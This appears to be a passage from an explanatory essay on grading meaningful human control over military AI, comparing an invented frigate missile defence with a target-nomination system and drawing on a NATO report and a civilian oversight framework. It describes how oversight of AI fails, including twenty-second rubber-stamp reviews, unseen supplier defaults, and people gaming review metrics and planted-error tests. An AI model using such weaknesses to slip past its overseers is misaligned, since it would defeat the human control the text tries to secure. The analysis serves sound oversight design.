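An assessor might compare a frigate's missile defence with a target-nomination system ashore. The missile defence fires without anyone approving the individual shot. In automatic mode it attacks only objects flying towards the ship lower than 300 metres and faster than 200 metres a second, which no airliner does. The captain may use this mode for four hours at a time and must switch it off when friendly aircraft are due. The target-nomination system proposes people for air strikes, and an officer approves every strike.

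| Decision | Ship's missile defence | Target-nomination system |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and mission | **High.** Parliament approved it for use at sea and refused to let the navy use it beside a town | **Medium.** The ministry bought it to sort intelligence, and the minister approved its use for strikes only after commanders had come to depend on it |
| Targets and tolerable error | **High.** The minister signed the height and speed limits after reading the test results | **Low.** The cut-off is the supplier's default of 80, and no commander knew that she could change it |
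| Data, tests and version | **Medium.** The navy retests every version and has sent one back, but never tested more than six missiles at once | **Low.** The supplier installs updates each month, and nobody retests |
| Supplier's conditions | **Medium.** The supplier sets none, but only its engineers can repair the software | **Medium.** The supplier bars some uses and can withdraw at 90 days' notice, but the ministry has tested a substitute |
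| Release of each weapon | **Medium.** Captains left it off on 9 of 41 patrols, twice against their staff's advice and without harm to their careers, but cannot stop a single shot | **Low.** Officers take about twenty seconds, caught 6 of 40 planted errors, and see rejected names return on the next shift |
| Investigation and withdrawal | **High.** After it fired at a towed target by mistake, an outside board reported in ten weeks and the navy suspended automatic mode | **Low.** The unit investigates its own strikes, has finished 3 of 14 cases, and no longer has the analysts who could replace the system |

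The ship's defence has the better profile, but an assessor who asked only whether a human approves each strike would have ranked the systems the other way round. The navy, the minister and the captain each made decisions that changed what the weapon could hit, and they knew enough to make them. The officer ashore makes the final decision on every strike, but other people's choices, or their failure to choose, have already settled most of what she will do.

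The grade for releasing the ship's weapons is debatable. One assessor might call it high, because the limits exclude everything the navy does not want to hit and captains clearly feel free to leave the system off. Another might call it low, because an unexpected friendly jet flying low and fast would be shot down before anyone could intervene. A medium grade reflects that the captain decides whether the system may fire at all during those four hours, while the software decides when and at what. Assessors who disagree should publish both sets of reasons, since the disagreement is more useful to a minister than a compromise grade.

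The facts in this example are invented, and different facts would change the grades. If the officers ashore had half an hour for each name, recent images and the power to remove a name permanently, and they caught 36 of the 40 planted errors, their control over weapon release would earn a high grade. The ship would then have the lower grade for that decision. The ship's grades would drop if the navy sent it, with the same limits, to a strait crowded with allied aircraft. The grades apply to a system in a particular place under a particular command, so assessors need to repeat them after an update, a new mission or a change in the enemy's habits. Boardman and McNeish expect reassessment during an operation to be difficult but necessary if people are to stay in control.

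The comparison leaves out how much harm each system does. Detecting a missile in an empty sky is also easier than distinguishing a fighter from a civilian, and a ship's defence system may be worth having for reasons unrelated to its grades.

### The NATO report and the oversight framework

The procedure overlaps with two broader pieces of work from 2026. One is NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the report of the research group whose work Boardman and McNeish draw on. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report presents 17 approaches, ranging from technical design to training, and treats meaningful human control as something people have to maintain throughout a system's life and across the organisations around it. It sorts control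 by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, whether one person or several do so, and whether it is direct or indirect. The scheme ranks neither real-time nor prior control above the other, and under it the frigate's captain mostly exercises control beforehand, while the officer ashore exercises it in real time.

The group's work is mainly about building control into a system, while the procedure is for checking what became of that control afterwards. Both involve testing. Boardman and McNeish reproduce sample requirements that the group drafted for buyers, including one that a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable, and they expect many of the acceptance tests to involve real users in live or simulated conditions. A planted-error exercise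 is one way to set that measure. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors with ten minutes each and 15 per cent with twenty seconds, the buyer has some idea of how much time is sufficient. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a member of the group, argued in a 2023 summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the principle of meaningful human control can work only with more detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation.

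The other work, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), comes from civilian research. It defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and divides it into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, they watch for trends and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce rules and contracts. For military AI, these layers correspond roughly to releasing each weapon, choosing data and versions, and investigating failures.

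The framework is more useful than the procedure for explaining a bad result. According to the framework, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention also requires that she is able to act and that the action is feasible at that moment. Assessors who find that reviewers caught 6 of 40 errors can check these conditions one at a time. The reviewers may not have been given a recent image, may have had one and not opened it, or may have mistaken a playground for a parade ground. Or they may have recognised a school and kept quiet because the last officer to object lost her post. Better images would help reviewers who lacked a recent one, but not those who were afraid to object.

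Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, whereas the procedure establishes who has the last word. The results can differ, so a ministry should want both. For example, a supplier might reduce harm by choosing a cautious cut-off without the commander knowing that anyone had chosen it. The reduction would count under Gaube and colleagues' framework, but the decision would still get a low grade under the procedure, because the same supplier could choose a reckless cut-off next month.

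Unlike the procedure, the framework has also been tried a little in practice. Its developers used their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. None of the four cases was military, and none involved an opponent who wanted the overseers to fail.

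### Secrecy, exercises and good figures

Armed forces will keep much of the evidence secret, often with good reason. For example, a published list of the errors that reviewers miss would help enemies disguise themselves. Assessors with security clearances can work inside the ministry and publish only the grades, much as parliamentary committees do with intelligence. If the ministry refuses them a record, they should write "unknown" and name the missing record. A medium grade would reward the refusal, and a low one would imply knowledge that nobody outside the ministry has, although parliament might reasonably treat an unknown as low when voting on money. Outsiders without clearances can still examine purchases, contract conditions and unfinished investigations through the traces they leave in budgets, court files and the press.

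Reviewers may perform better or worse in an exercise than in war. They may read more carefully when they know assessors are watching than they would at night, weeks into a campaign. But they may also care less, because no one will die if they are wrong. Airport tests partly avoid this problem because they happen during ordinary work, and screeners know the machine will test them but not when. An army could come closer to this by running unannounced exercises during normal shifts, with the link to weapons physically cut. These exercises would still lack an enemy who adapts after learning what the reviewers look for. A good result in an exercise is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because reviewers who miss most errors with ample time and no danger are unlikely to do better under attack.

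People who know what assessors count can improve the figure without improving control. Reviewers whose commander wants a rejection rate of 10 per cent can reject every tenth name. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it to lengthen the recorded review time, and a unit can close its investigations early to raise the number completed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets create the opposite pressure by rewarding people for accepting the AI's output quickly.

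Planted errors are harder to fake, but whoever writes them can still make them easy to catch. If almost everyone catches them, the scores also stop distinguishing good reviewers from poor ones. Buser and colleagues found the measure dependable only when airport screeners missed more than one planted image in ten. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommended in 2005 a large collection of planted items that represents what screeners have to find. The European airport replaced at least a tenth of its collection every year.

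The consequences of test scores also affect how people approach the test. European Union rules send airport screeners below a certain score to extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. This gives screeners a reason to try, but also a reason to learn to recognise planted images by their flaws. For a targeting cell, it would be safer to keep individual scores from promotion boards and hold commanders responsible for the team's result, since they control its time, staff and sources. An office that neither runs nor sells the system should supply the planted cases, and commanders should not see them beforehand.
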